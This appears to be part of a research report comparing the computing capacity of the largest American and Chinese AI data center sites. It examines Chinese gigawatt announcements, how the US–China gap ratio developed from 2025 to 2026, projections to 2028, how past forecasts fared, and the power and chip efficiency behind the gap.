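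The four Chinese sites together would have about 320,000 H100e if Wuhu is the same size as Horinger. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had around 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate was up to 2.8 million. The four sites would therefore account for only 11–16% of the country's capacity. Epoch AI's database covers 46% of the world's capacity.

The rest could be in many places. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centers that Chinese companies and governments had built or announced by mid-2024. China Mobile, the country's largest telecom operator, has built what RCR Wireless calls a huge AI data center in Inner Mongolia, but Cottier and Bye do not name it among the leading sites.

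Another possible large site is in the far west. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved dozens of projects that would use chips the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The plans would put about 80,500 H100s and H200s in one place. Each counts as one H100e, so a single site with all of them would be the size of Horinger. However, the developers may never have obtained the chips.

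Some reports don't give a site's location, which makes them hard to check against satellite images. For example, Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished a one-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. A gigawatt site would be conspicuous once analysts found it, but they would still have difficulty determining how much of it was running.

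Everlyn and colleagues instead tried to count every data center in China, building by building. In September 2026 they put total capacity at over 24 gigawatts, spread over more than 1,000 facilities and 60 operators. This excludes about 20 gigawatts with scheduled opening dates and 30 that companies had only announced. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15.

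The total includes data centers of all kinds. State telecom carriers own about a third of the capacity, and much of the industry developed by renting space to many small customers. Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have 560 MW of IT power, or about 2% of the total, and the average facility is at most about 24 MW. Many buildings have empty space, even though capacity suitable for AI is scarce. SemiAnalysis had not yet added AI capacity to its count, so the count cannot be converted into H100e, but it shows how many buildings a search for AI sites would have to rule out.

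The supply of chips limits how large a hidden site could be. A site with 250,000 H100e, twice the estimate for Ulanqab, would need 9–12% of China's AI computing capacity and, if it used 910Cs, about 450 MW of IT power. A large company could assemble that much capacity, and Epoch AI might not have found the site yet. A hidden site as large as Colossus 2 would need more than half of China's AI computing capacity, which is very unlikely because many Chinese companies are competing for chips.

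## Chinese gigawatt announcements and what is known to be running

Several Chinese projects reported in 2025 and 2026 would be much larger than VNET's campus in Ulanqab, which has 221 MW of IT power. Three of them are supposed to reach a gigawatt or more. If one of these were full and running, the gap ratio would be far below 12. But the reports often give only a site's design capacity, not how many chips it contains or how many are working. American announcements have the same problem, because many of the multigigawatt sites in the news won't reach full power for years, as The Information has reported.

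### Z.ai's gigawatt site

On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which develops the GLM AI models, had completed a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) and many other outlets repeated the story. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Bloomberg's source said that part of the site was operating and that Z.ai had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

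A gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs would be a huge amount of computing capacity by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab works out at about 557 H100e per megawatt of IT power, so a site with a gigawatt of IT power would have:

1,000 MW × 557 H100e per MW ≈ 557,000 H100e

That is about 730,000 chips. If the gigawatt also has to power the cooling, about 770 MW is left for the computers, enough for 560,000 chips (430,000 H100e). In either case, Colossus 2 would be only about three times as large.

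It is very unlikely that Z.ai had that many chips. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Z.ai would have needed 60–80% of them. A full site would also have cost about $29–38 billion, based on Ulanqab's estimated $8.4 billion for 221 MW, but Z.ai had raised several billion dollars by selling shares in Hong Kong and expected annual recurring revenue of about $1 billion. A landlord or lender could have paid for part of the site, but no report mentions one.

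The only chip figure in the reports is far smaller. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would have 38,000 H100e and need about 68 MW, less than a tenth of the site's power. The source gave only a minimum, so the clusters could be larger, and some or all of them could be elsewhere. Accounts differ on their location. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) reports at least 10,000 chips installed at the new site. Running 10,000 chips would need only about 14 MW.

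Z.ai may also be using chips from companies other than Huawei. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, puts 2025 shipments by Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, at 142,000. The day after Bloomberg's report, Z.ai completed its purchase of XCore Sigma, whose software helps developers make better use of AI chips from different makers. A site that mixed chips from several makers would be easier to supply but harder to use for one large training run, because the chips have different software and communication systems.

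The evidence for the site itself comes from anonymous sources. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cites people familiar with the matter, and 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* repeats a Chinese financial newspaper's report, which also cites insiders. The insiders in both reports may be the same people. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Chang's request for comment. The company's shares rose 37% on the day of the news, after losing more than 40% in a week.

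James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, found that the location, cost and construction timeline were undisclosed, and no later public report seems to have supplied them. Z.ai's site is still the most likely of these projects to change the gap ratio. If working 910Cs filled a quarter of it, it would have 110,000–140,000 H100e, about the same as Ulanqab, but nothing published so far shows that it has that much.

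### DeepSeek and Envision in Ulanqab

Bloomberg reported on July 30, 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to build its own one-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, about 350 km from Beijing, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). The Next Web adds that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan and that the campus could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The site therefore adds nothing to China's operating capacity in 2026.

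Reports of a chip order followed in September. The Next Web wrote that the order's size and chip type were not public, but TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who put it at a minimum of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Huawei already has at Horinger.

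The order would also leave most of the campus empty. Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger will need 135 MW of IT power for about 76,000 chips of the same type, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need about 284 MW, or 370 MW with cooling. Even if DeepSeek used the whole gigawatt for 950DTs, it would have only 210,000–270,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1 has now.

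The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) reports that the timing depends on Huawei's output, so DeepSeek may have to wait for the chips. In September 2026 Huawei was already deploying a half-size Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 chips. That cluster and DeepSeek's order together require 416,000 chips, or about 680,000 if Huawei builds the SuperCluster at the originally planned size of more than 520,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so at least some of the chips would have to be made in 2027.

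The order would be a large step up for DeepSeek. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that that many chips would use about 23 MW. They could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later stage of training, but the allocation isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained its V4 model from scratch on Huawei hardware.

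A third company, the green energy firm Envision, made a much bigger claim about Ulanqab. In a press release on August 6, 2026, Envision (2026) announced that it had commissioned its Galaxy Campus, with "the world's largest single AI data center building". The campus is designed to grow to more than 2 GW, and the building is designed to support up to a million AI chips.

Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that only the first phase of the facility had opened. That phase has 120 MW, 6% of the planned total, and Envision had allocated it to two local technology companies. The claim became broader as others repeated it. The headline of China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) presents the whole facility as finished, and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy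 strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes China's largest AI computing park as already in operation.

An allocation doesn't show that the tenants have installed their chips. If they filled the first phase with Huawei chips, it would have between 25,000 H100e (assuming 950DTs, with cooling included in the 120 MW) and 67,000 H100e (assuming 910Cs, with cooling excluded). VNET's campus in the same city, which Epoch AI says is part of a 10 GW project, is at a similarly early stage relative to the company's ambitions.

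### Meituan's 50,000-chip training run

In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed that it had trained its model LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which makes the training run look enormous. But LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, or piece of text. The average is about 48 billion. Cunningham estimates the computation with a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives:

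6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If every parameter had been active for every token, the run would have needed about 33 times as much.

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the 910C, with 128 GB, and the 950 series, with at least 112 GB. The chip is most likely the 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar one from another Chinese company.

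Cunningham then assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, the rate Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. To allow for failures and restarts, Cunningham assumed that the cluster made progress between 40% and 75% of the time. The central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. A run of that length is realistic for a company, so the claim is plausible.

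Outsiders cannot check Meituan's account, however. The company says the run finished without engineers having to go back to an earlier version of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips. It has not published how long the run took, what share of the chips' maximum speed it used, how often the chips failed or how much time was lost to recovery.

Even if Meituan's claims are all true, its cluster is small by American standards. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so a 910B should provide about half as much computing, or 0.38 H100e. The cluster would then have about 19,000 H100e. Colossus 1 had five times as much in September 2024, and Colossus 2 now has almost 80 times as much. LongCat is evidence that Chinese companies can run large training jobs on domestic chips, which some forecasters doubted, but it is weak evidence about the size of China's largest site.

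### Earlier plans for Xinjiang, Qinghai and Wuhu

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for 39 data centers, most of them in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The developers wanted to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, despite the export controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest site would have had about 70% of the capacity. That is about 80,500 H100e, compared with about 300,000 at New Carlisle, the largest American site at the time.

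Local authorities had authorized construction, but there is no public confirmation that the developers obtained the chips. The planned 80,500 H100e is about 12% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025, so the quantity alone doesn't rule the plan out. But Epoch AI's researchers named only Wuhu and Ulanqab as likely to match or exceed Horinger, and neither is in the west, so either the western site does not exist at its planned size or the researchers have not found it.

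The Financial Times described Wuhu's plans in 2025, and other outlets called the scheme the "Stargate of China". Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes the city as an emerging data center hub for the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. One of its digital industrial parks apparently focuses on online games, animation, film and television, so data center spending in Wuhu may not all go to AI training.

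At Ulanqab's cost per unit of computing, the scheme's reported $37 billion would buy about 540,000 H100e if all of it went to AI, an average of 36,000 for each of the 15 companies. Huawei's own campus is the only part of the scheme with a useful estimate. OpenAI's Stargate also covers several sites, but one of them, Abilene, has about a million H100e.

### Exaflops and chip counts

Chinese officials usually give computing capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS), each equal to 10¹⁸ operations per second. The figure means little unless they also state the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a given total takes half as many H100s if it is measured at 8 bits.

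*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official national total of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, measured at 16 bits, which equals about 800,000 H100e. Misreading it as an 8-bit figure would give only 400,000. Other official figures use 32 bits, including the national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 described in *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). AI chips are much slower at 32-bit arithmetic, so the June total does not show that China reached more than twice its target six months early.

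Official totals can also disagree. In May 2026, Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) put Inner Mongolia's AI capacity at 277 EFLOPS, or 17% of the national total. For the same month, China Daily put it at 297 EFLOPS, or about one-seventh of the national total. The national total would be about 1,600 EFLOPS based on the first pair of figures and about 2,100 based on the second.

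Neither source gives the number format for Inner Mongolia's 277 EFLOPS, which would be about 280,000 H100e at 16 bits or 140,000 at 8 bits. Epoch AI's satellite estimates for VNET's campus and Horinger total 164,000 H100e in mid-May 2026, more than the 8-bit figure for the whole region. Officials were therefore probably using 16 bits, unless Epoch AI's estimates are too high. Trivium China's comparison of the region with Colossus 1 also fits 16 bits.

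On that reading, all the AI data centers in Inner Mongolia together had about a fifth of Colossus 2's current capacity. The region plans to invest 731 billion yuan (roughly $108 billion) in computing infrastructure, but projects already operating account for only 7.46% of this.

The word "cluster" also causes confusion. The Horinger Data Center Cluster is an administrative grouping that includes data center parks in two cities, Hohhot and Ulanqab. It is not a single site or a set of chips that can work on one job. China Daily credits it with 273 EFLOPS of AI capacity, which would be about 276,000 H100e at 16 bits, the same as Colossus 1.

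Envision also gave no number format for its figure of a million petaflops. The figure equals about 505,000 H100e at 8 bits or about a million at 16 bits. Divided among a million chips, it is one petaflop per chip, which matches the 8-bit speed of Huawei's 950DT. If Envision had that chip in mind, the lower H100e estimate is more likely.

Chip counts are just as ambiguous when the chip type is missing. Globaia lists 213,211 chips at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, more than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. If they are H20s, as Epoch AI assumes, they are equivalent to only 32,000 H100s. The same number of 910Cs would be equivalent to 162,000 H100s, and the same number of B200s to 533,000.

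The number of Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip also depends on the task. Liang reportedly counted four Huawei chips as one of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds this reasonable for running finished models, where memory speed often matters most. For training, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten 910Cs or 950DTs, because Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. A 910C's rated 8-bit speed is almost a third of a GB300's, so H100e figures probably overstate Chinese sites' training capacity.

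### Claims and confirmation

| Claim | Original source | Date | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai has completed a 1 GW site with Chinese chips, and part of it is operating | Bloomberg | July 2026 | No official details; location and number of working chips unknown |
| DeepSeek will build a 1 GW campus in Ulanqab | Bloomberg | July 2026 | Unconfirmed plan; partial opening expected in late 2027 or early 2028 |
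| DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Unnamed people familiar with the plan | September 2026 | Unconfirmed; equals about 80,000 H100e |
| Envision's Ulanqab campus will have over 2 GW and a million chips | Envision | August 2026 | First phase of 120 MW reported open; chips unknown |
| Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips | Meituan | June 2026 | Plausible, but not independently verified; about 19,000 H100e |
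| Developers will install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai | Bloomberg | July 2025 | Construction approvals; no public evidence that the chips arrived |
| Wuhu is building a "Stargate of China" | Financial Times | 2025 | Data centers of 15 companies; only Huawei's has a size estimate |
| Inner Mongolia has 277 EFLOPS of AI capacity | Chinese state media | May 2026 | Regional total for many sites; number format not given |

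## Whether the gap grew as fast as forecast

At the end of November 2026, the largest American site had about 12 times the computing capacity of the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI had found, up from about three times a year earlier. The forecasters who expected American sites to pull ahead were therefore right about 2026. The longer trend is less clear, because there are few good estimates for Chinese sites before late 2025, and the ratio may have been higher in mid-2025 than in November 2026.

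### The gap ratio since July 2025

Epoch AI dates each expansion of the sites it tracks, which makes it possible to calculate the gap ratio for any date. On July 1, 2025, for example, Amazon's New Carlisle site had 300,000 H100e. VNET's campus in Ulanqab, whose first building opened that day by Epoch AI's estimate, had 21,000:

300,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 14.3

| Date | US record (H100e) | Chinese record (H100e) | Gap ratio | Difference (H100e) | Months behind |
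|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14.3 | 279,000 | Over 10 |
| October 14, 2025 | 388,000 | 21,000 | 18.5 | 367,000 | Over 14 |
| November 1, 2025 | 388,000 | 94,000 | 4.1 | 294,000 | 14 |
| December 1, 2025 | 388,000 | 123,000 | 3.2 | 265,000 | 9.5 |
| December 23, 2025 | 471,000 | 123,000 | 3.8 | 348,000 | 10 |
| March 23, 2026 | 686,000 | 123,000 | 5.6 | 563,000 | 13 |
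| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 123,000 | 9.0 | 989,000 | 16 |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12.0 | 1,352,000 | 21 |

The last column is the number of months since the American record passed the size of the Chinese record on that date. When China sets a new record, this number is how many months after the US China reached that size.

The ratio fell from 18 to 3 in seven weeks because three more buildings opened at Ulanqab. Epoch AI inferred the opening dates from the state of construction, and they could be wrong by six months. The buildings can't have opened much earlier, since the images show them unfinished that summer, but they may have opened later. If they opened six months later, Alibaba's Zhangbei site would have been China's largest in March 2026, with 32,000 H100e, and the ratio that month would have been 21 instead of 5.6.

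The October peak is also doubtful. In its June 2026 series, Epoch AI estimated that Zhangbei had 66,000 H100e in September 2025, four times the current estimate. With that figure, the October ratio would have been 5.9.

The growth in the ratio since December 2025 is more certain. The comparison uses the same Chinese site throughout, so an error in its size would change every ratio by the same factor and wouldn't affect the growth. Between December 1, 2025 and November 30, 2026, the size of the largest American cluster rose 3.8-fold. Because the Chinese figure didn't change, the ratio rose by the same factor.

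The estimated ratio would be too high if a Chinese site had grown unnoticed. A fifth building at Ulanqab was nearly finished in May 2026. If it is already running, the campus has about 176,000 H100e and the ratio is 8.4. Huawei's half-size Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which was still in testing in September, would have about 129,000 H100e at full capacity and would lower the ratio only to 11.4.

The size of the gap today is harder to pin down. If Epoch AI's 80% error factors, 1.3 for Colossus 2 and 1.5 for VNET's campus, are independent, they combine as follows:

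exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 1.6

The 80% range for the current ratio is therefore about 7 to 19.

### A baseline for early 2025

The satellite series shows no operating AI capacity in China before June 2025, when Huawei's first building at Horinger opened. China already had about 1.5 million H100e by then, so the series must leave out older clusters. If any of those clusters had more than 21,000 H100e, the ratio of 14 for July 2025 is too high.

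*GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, lists systems from this earlier period, but its dataset is hard to use for calculating the gap. To protect sources, the dataset omits names and links for Chinese entries and rounds their values to one significant figure. A Chinese cluster listed at 20,000 H100e could have between 15,000 and 25,000, so Colossus 1, with 200,000 in early 2025, would be 8 to 13 times as large. Without a name, readers also can't check the entry against satellite images. Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and directs readers to its newer database of sites.

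The national totals from the same research give a steadier baseline. Rating each chip at the lowest precision it supports, Pilz and colleagues counted 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China. Colossus 1 had 24% of the American total. A Chinese system with the same share of the Chinese total would have had 26,000 H100e:

200,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 7.7

At 16-bit precision, the American total was five times the Chinese one, so the same assumption gives a ratio of 5. But the ratio would be 4.5 if the largest Chinese system had 40% of the 110,000, and 12 if it had 15%. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips suggest a similar range. The ratio would be 4 if they were all as fast as H100s and in one place, but some were the much weaker H20s, so the ratio would be higher.

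A reasonable guess for the ratio in March 2025 is therefore between 5 and 8. If the ratio reaches 12 by November 2026, the gap will have grown 1.5- to 2.4-fold in about 21 months, or roughly 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year. That is much slower than the growth during 2026 alone, because the opening of the Ulanqab buildings narrowed the gap in between. This also suggests that the ratio in July 2025 was between about 8 and 12, not 14.

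### Why Epoch AI's published ratio is 14

The best-known figure for the gap comes from Cottier and Bye, who found that Huawei's Horinger campus has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7.3%

The inverse is a ratio of about 14. This is higher than the 9 in the table for the same period because Horinger, which Cottier and Bye chose as a case study, is probably not China's largest site.

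The wide 90% interval for Horinger makes the ratio very uncertain. In late November Epoch AI also raised its estimate for Colossus 2, so the 7% is out of date:

| Chinese site | H100e | Ratio with Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 | Ratio with Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low end | 36,000 | 31 | 41 |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 14 | 18 |
| Horinger, high end | 141,000 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
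| VNET, central estimate | 123,000 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

Horinger now has about 5.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, with a range of 2.4% to 9.6%.

The ranges for Horinger and VNET overlap, so Horinger could be the larger of the two. This affects the gap ratio slightly. When several sites have similar but uncertain sizes, the largest is likely to be bigger than the highest central estimate, because any of them could be bigger than expected. If Huawei's Wuhu site has about 90,000 H100e and the errors are independent, the middle estimate for the largest of the three sites is around 135,000 H100e, which would put the current ratio at about 11.

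### The absolute difference and the time lag

In the satellite series, the ratio between the two records fell slightly from July 2025 to November 2026, from 14 to 12, while the difference between them grew almost fivefold, from 279,000 to 1,352,000 H100e. When two sites grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant while the difference grows at that rate. The difference is therefore a poor test of whether China is falling further behind, although it does show how much more computing the leading American site can offer its users.

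The time lag was 14 months when the Chinese record reached 94,000 H100e and 9.5 months when it reached 123,000. Much of that drop occurs because Epoch AI's series has Colossus 1 jump from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e on February 17, 2025, although xAI presumably installed the chips over several months. On Epoch AI's smooth trend line, the American record passed 123,000 around the start of November 2024, which makes the lag 13 months.

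Epoch AI knows of no new Chinese record since then. No known Chinese site has reached 200,000 H100e, so the lag at that size is already at least 21 months and will keep growing until one does. Even if Ulanqab's fifth building opened at the end of 2026, the campus would only then match a size that the American record had passed more than 22 months earlier.

These lags are shorter than the lag in chips, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years through 2030. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by putting more chips in one place, as people who expected China to keep pace had predicted.

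### Projections to the end of 2027

Epoch AI's projections suggest that the ratio will fall for most of 2027 and then rise again:

| Date | US record (H100e) | Chinese record (H100e) | Gap ratio | Difference (H100e) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 1,475,000 | 176,000 | 8.4 | 1,299,000 | 22 |
| February 2027 | 1,824,000 | 176,000 | 10.4 | 1,648,000 | 24 |
| September 2027 | 1,824,000 | 388,000 | 4.7 | 1,436,000 | 23 |
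| October 2027 | 2,000,000 | 388,000 | 5.2 | 1,612,000 | 24 |
| November 2027 | 3,500,000 | 388,000 | 9.0 | 3,112,000 | 25 |
| January 2028 | 3,700,000 | 388,000 | 9.5 | 3,312,000 | 27 |

The ratio would fall to 4.7 because no new American record is expected during the period when VNET is due to complete its nine buildings. The absolute difference would be slightly larger in September 2027 than in November 2026, and the largest Chinese site would still be nearly two years behind, even though China would seem, by the ratio alone, to have closed more than half of the gap. After the next American sites open, the ratio would return to about 9, a little below its current level.

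Small changes in the schedule would greatly change the US–China ratio. VNET's campus may not be complete until early 2028. If it still had only 176,000 H100e in November 2027 and the QTS site at Cedar Rapids opened on time, the ratio would be 20. If VNET finished on time and both Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion were late, Google's Goodnight site would be the largest cluster and the ratio would stay near 5. Cedar Rapids already seems to be behind schedule.

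The type of chip could also change the result. Filling VNET's remaining buildings with Huawei's Ascend 950DT instead of the 910C would leave the campus with about 250,000 H100e, making the ratio 7.3 in September and 14 in November 2027. If Elon Musk doubled the power of Colossus 2 in early 2027, the site would have nearly 3 million H100e. The ratio would then be about 17 in January and, with VNET on schedule, 7.6 in September.

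Most of the other known Chinese projects are too small to change these figures much. By Epoch AI's projections, Colossus 2 would still be about 13 times as large as Horinger in February 2028. Z.ai's gigawatt site is the main unknown, because a full gigawatt there would reduce the current ratio to around 3.

### Growth of the American record

Since August 2024 the American record has doubled about every seven months, faster than the nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues assumed in their April 2025 projection. The projection began with Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100e. From that point, the record rose 7.4-fold in just over 21 months, or one doubling every 7.4 months.

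The two rates are measured slightly differently. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance and Epoch AI now uses 8-bit, but this makes little difference because a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at either precision. A more important difference is that Pilz and colleagues fitted their trend to systems in the world's top ten, many of which were well below the record, while Epoch AI follows only the largest site. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, includes the predicted 2.5-fold.

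The projected cluster sizes were more clearly too low. Pilz and colleagues projected 500,000 H100e for June 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 by the middle of that month. The record was still below 800,000 at the start of the month, so a comparison on a single day can exaggerate the error. But by the end of November the projection would have reached roughly 750,000, and the actual record was still about twice that.

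The projection for June 2026 was 300,000 chips, each equivalent to about 1.7 H100s. Colossus 2 had 440,000, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the number of chips and the performance per chip were both about 1.5 times as high as projected. Its total power was about 1.3 GW, compared with a projected 0.6 GW. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion, while the projection was $14 billion for hardware alone.

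The record can now grow more slowly and still meet the later projections. To reach 20 million H100e in June 2030, it would have to double only about every 11 months.

### How the forecasts did

Few forecasters gave a number for the largest site in either country. These are the forecasts that did, or that made some other claim about the largest sites, and were due by the end of 2026:

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Observed | Verdict |
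|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Xu | US–China AI gap in 2026 | Wider | Site ratio rose from 3.8 to 12 | Right for sites; no amount given |
| Amodei | Gap between leading clusters, next chip generation | Much wider than 2–3 times | 12 times in H100e | Right direction; no amount given |
| Pilz and colleagues | World's largest system, June 2026 | 500,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | Less than half the actual size |
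| SemiAnalysis | Colossus 2 reaches 1 GW | Around the end of 2025 | Total power April–June 2026; IT power November 2026 | 4–11 months too early |
| Epoch AI | Five US sites reach 1 GW of total power | January–July 2026 | Three had done so by November | Too early for all five |
| *AI 2027* | Largest Chinese site, end of 2026 | About 4 million H100e | 123,000 H100e | About 30 times too high |
| Nesov | Chinese system with all TSMC-made 910Cs | 840,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | Condition not met |
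| Eric Xu, Huawei | Atlas 950 SuperCluster, late 2026 | 265,000 H100e; world's largest | 129,000 H100e in deployment | Half the size; not the largest |

Amodei's forecast looks better when the gap is measured in H100e than when it is measured in number of chips. The starting figure of two to three times was a count of chips. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 580,000 Blackwell chips in late November 2026 and VNET's campus has an estimated 162,000 Ascend 910Cs, a ratio of 3.6, so by that measure the gap has widened only a little. In H100e, it grew from perhaps 5–8 times in early 2025 to 12 times. The growth that Amodei expected from the new generation of clusters therefore came mostly from better chips, which only a measure such as H100e can capture.

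The forecast for Colossus 2 comes from a SemiAnalysis report in autumn 2025. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the site had 200 MW running six months after xAI bought the warehouse, and a gigawatt was possible three months later. At the end of December it had about 239 MW of IT power. Forecasters who followed construction closely thus tended to expect individual sites to be ready too soon. Pilz and colleagues, who extended a trend, underestimated the record as a whole.

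*AI 2027* was the least accurate of the numerical forecasts. It correctly assumed that China would have a large stock of chips, but expected the government to put most new ones in one place. Nesov had named such concentration as a condition and thought it unlikely. Each known site holds only a small share of the country's chips, which suggests that this doubt was justified.

None of these forecasters stated a gap ratio for late 2026, but some of their figures imply one. Nesov's pooled system would have made the ratio 1.8, and Huawei's original plan would have made it 5.6. McGuire's forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 corresponds to a ratio of 25. The gap between sites might have been that large if they had been filled entirely with that year's chips. The observed ratio of 12 is closer to Huawei's plan than to McGuire's forecast in absolute terms,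 but proportionally it is about equally far from both.

Forecasts about chips and national capacity need separate treatment, since they could be right whatever happened at the largest sites:

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Huawei's computing output relative to Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% | Under 4%, by Epoch AI's estimate | Right so far |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei chips shipped in 2025 | 805,000 | About 812,000 | Right |
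| SemiAnalysis | Huawei output in 2026 with only Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | About 1.5 million chips of all types | Too low; other memory was available |
| Blablová and Rahman | Chinese AI hardware | At least one generation behind | 910C at 0.76 H100e, B200 at 2.5 | Right so far |
| Adamson and colleagues | US–China ratio of new capacity in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 | — | Conditions not met |
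| IFP | Same | 21–49 | — | Conditions not met |

The figure of 812,000 chips, from Tom's Hardware, is close to the 800,000 that McGuire's forecast used as a deliberately generous assumption for 2025. McGuire's middle case of 400,000 was too low. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's middle case of one million and generous case of two million.

RAND predicted that export controls would have more effect as clusters grew, but did not say by when. The gap widened in 2026, which is consistent with that prediction, but a delay in Chinese construction could also explain it.

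Other forecasts are not yet due:

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | World's largest system, June 2027 | 1 million H100e | Passed in June 2026 |
| Pilz and colleagues | World's largest system, June 2030 | 20 million H100e | 1,475,000 |
| Epoch AI | Next site much larger than Colossus 2 | Second half of 2027 | None yet |
| Huawei | Atlas 960 SuperCluster, late 2027 | 1 million H100e | Product launch moved forward |
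| McGuire | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, 2027 | 2% | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Dean | China's share of world capacity, end of 2027 | About 12% | Not comparable with site data |
| AI Futures Project | US–China ratio of national capacity, 2027 | About 5 | Not comparable with site data |

The longest-range forecast is in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, where a member of the AI Futures Project expected China to be significantly behind in 2027 but possibly ahead after 2030. Epoch AI's projections for the largest sites are consistent with the 2027 forecast, but they end in 2028, too early to test the forecast for after 2030.

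## Why the gap is this size: chips, power, money and policy

A large site can have more computing capacity than another because it uses more power or because it gets more computing from each megawatt. The two factors multiply:

Gap ratio = ratio of IT power × ratio of computing capacity per megawatt

### Power and efficiency

Horinger makes the clearest Chinese example. The figures below, from Epoch AI, describe both sites as of August 2026:

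| | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 1,112,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e | 13.7 |
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing capacity per MW | 1,180 H100e | 480 H100e | 2.5 |
| AI chips | 440,000 | 113,000 | 3.9 |
| Computing capacity per chip | 2.5 H100e | 0.72 H100e | 3.5 |
| IT power per chip | 2.15 kW | 1.50 kW | 1.4 |

Colossus 2 had 5.6 times the power of Horinger and 2.5 times the efficiency. The ratio between them would have fallen from 14 to 5.6 if Horinger had run Blackwell chips on its existing power, and to 2.5 if it had kept its own chips but had as much power as Colossus 2. In the latest figures, Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power of VNET's campus in Ulanqab and 2.1 times the efficiency, which is almost the same split.

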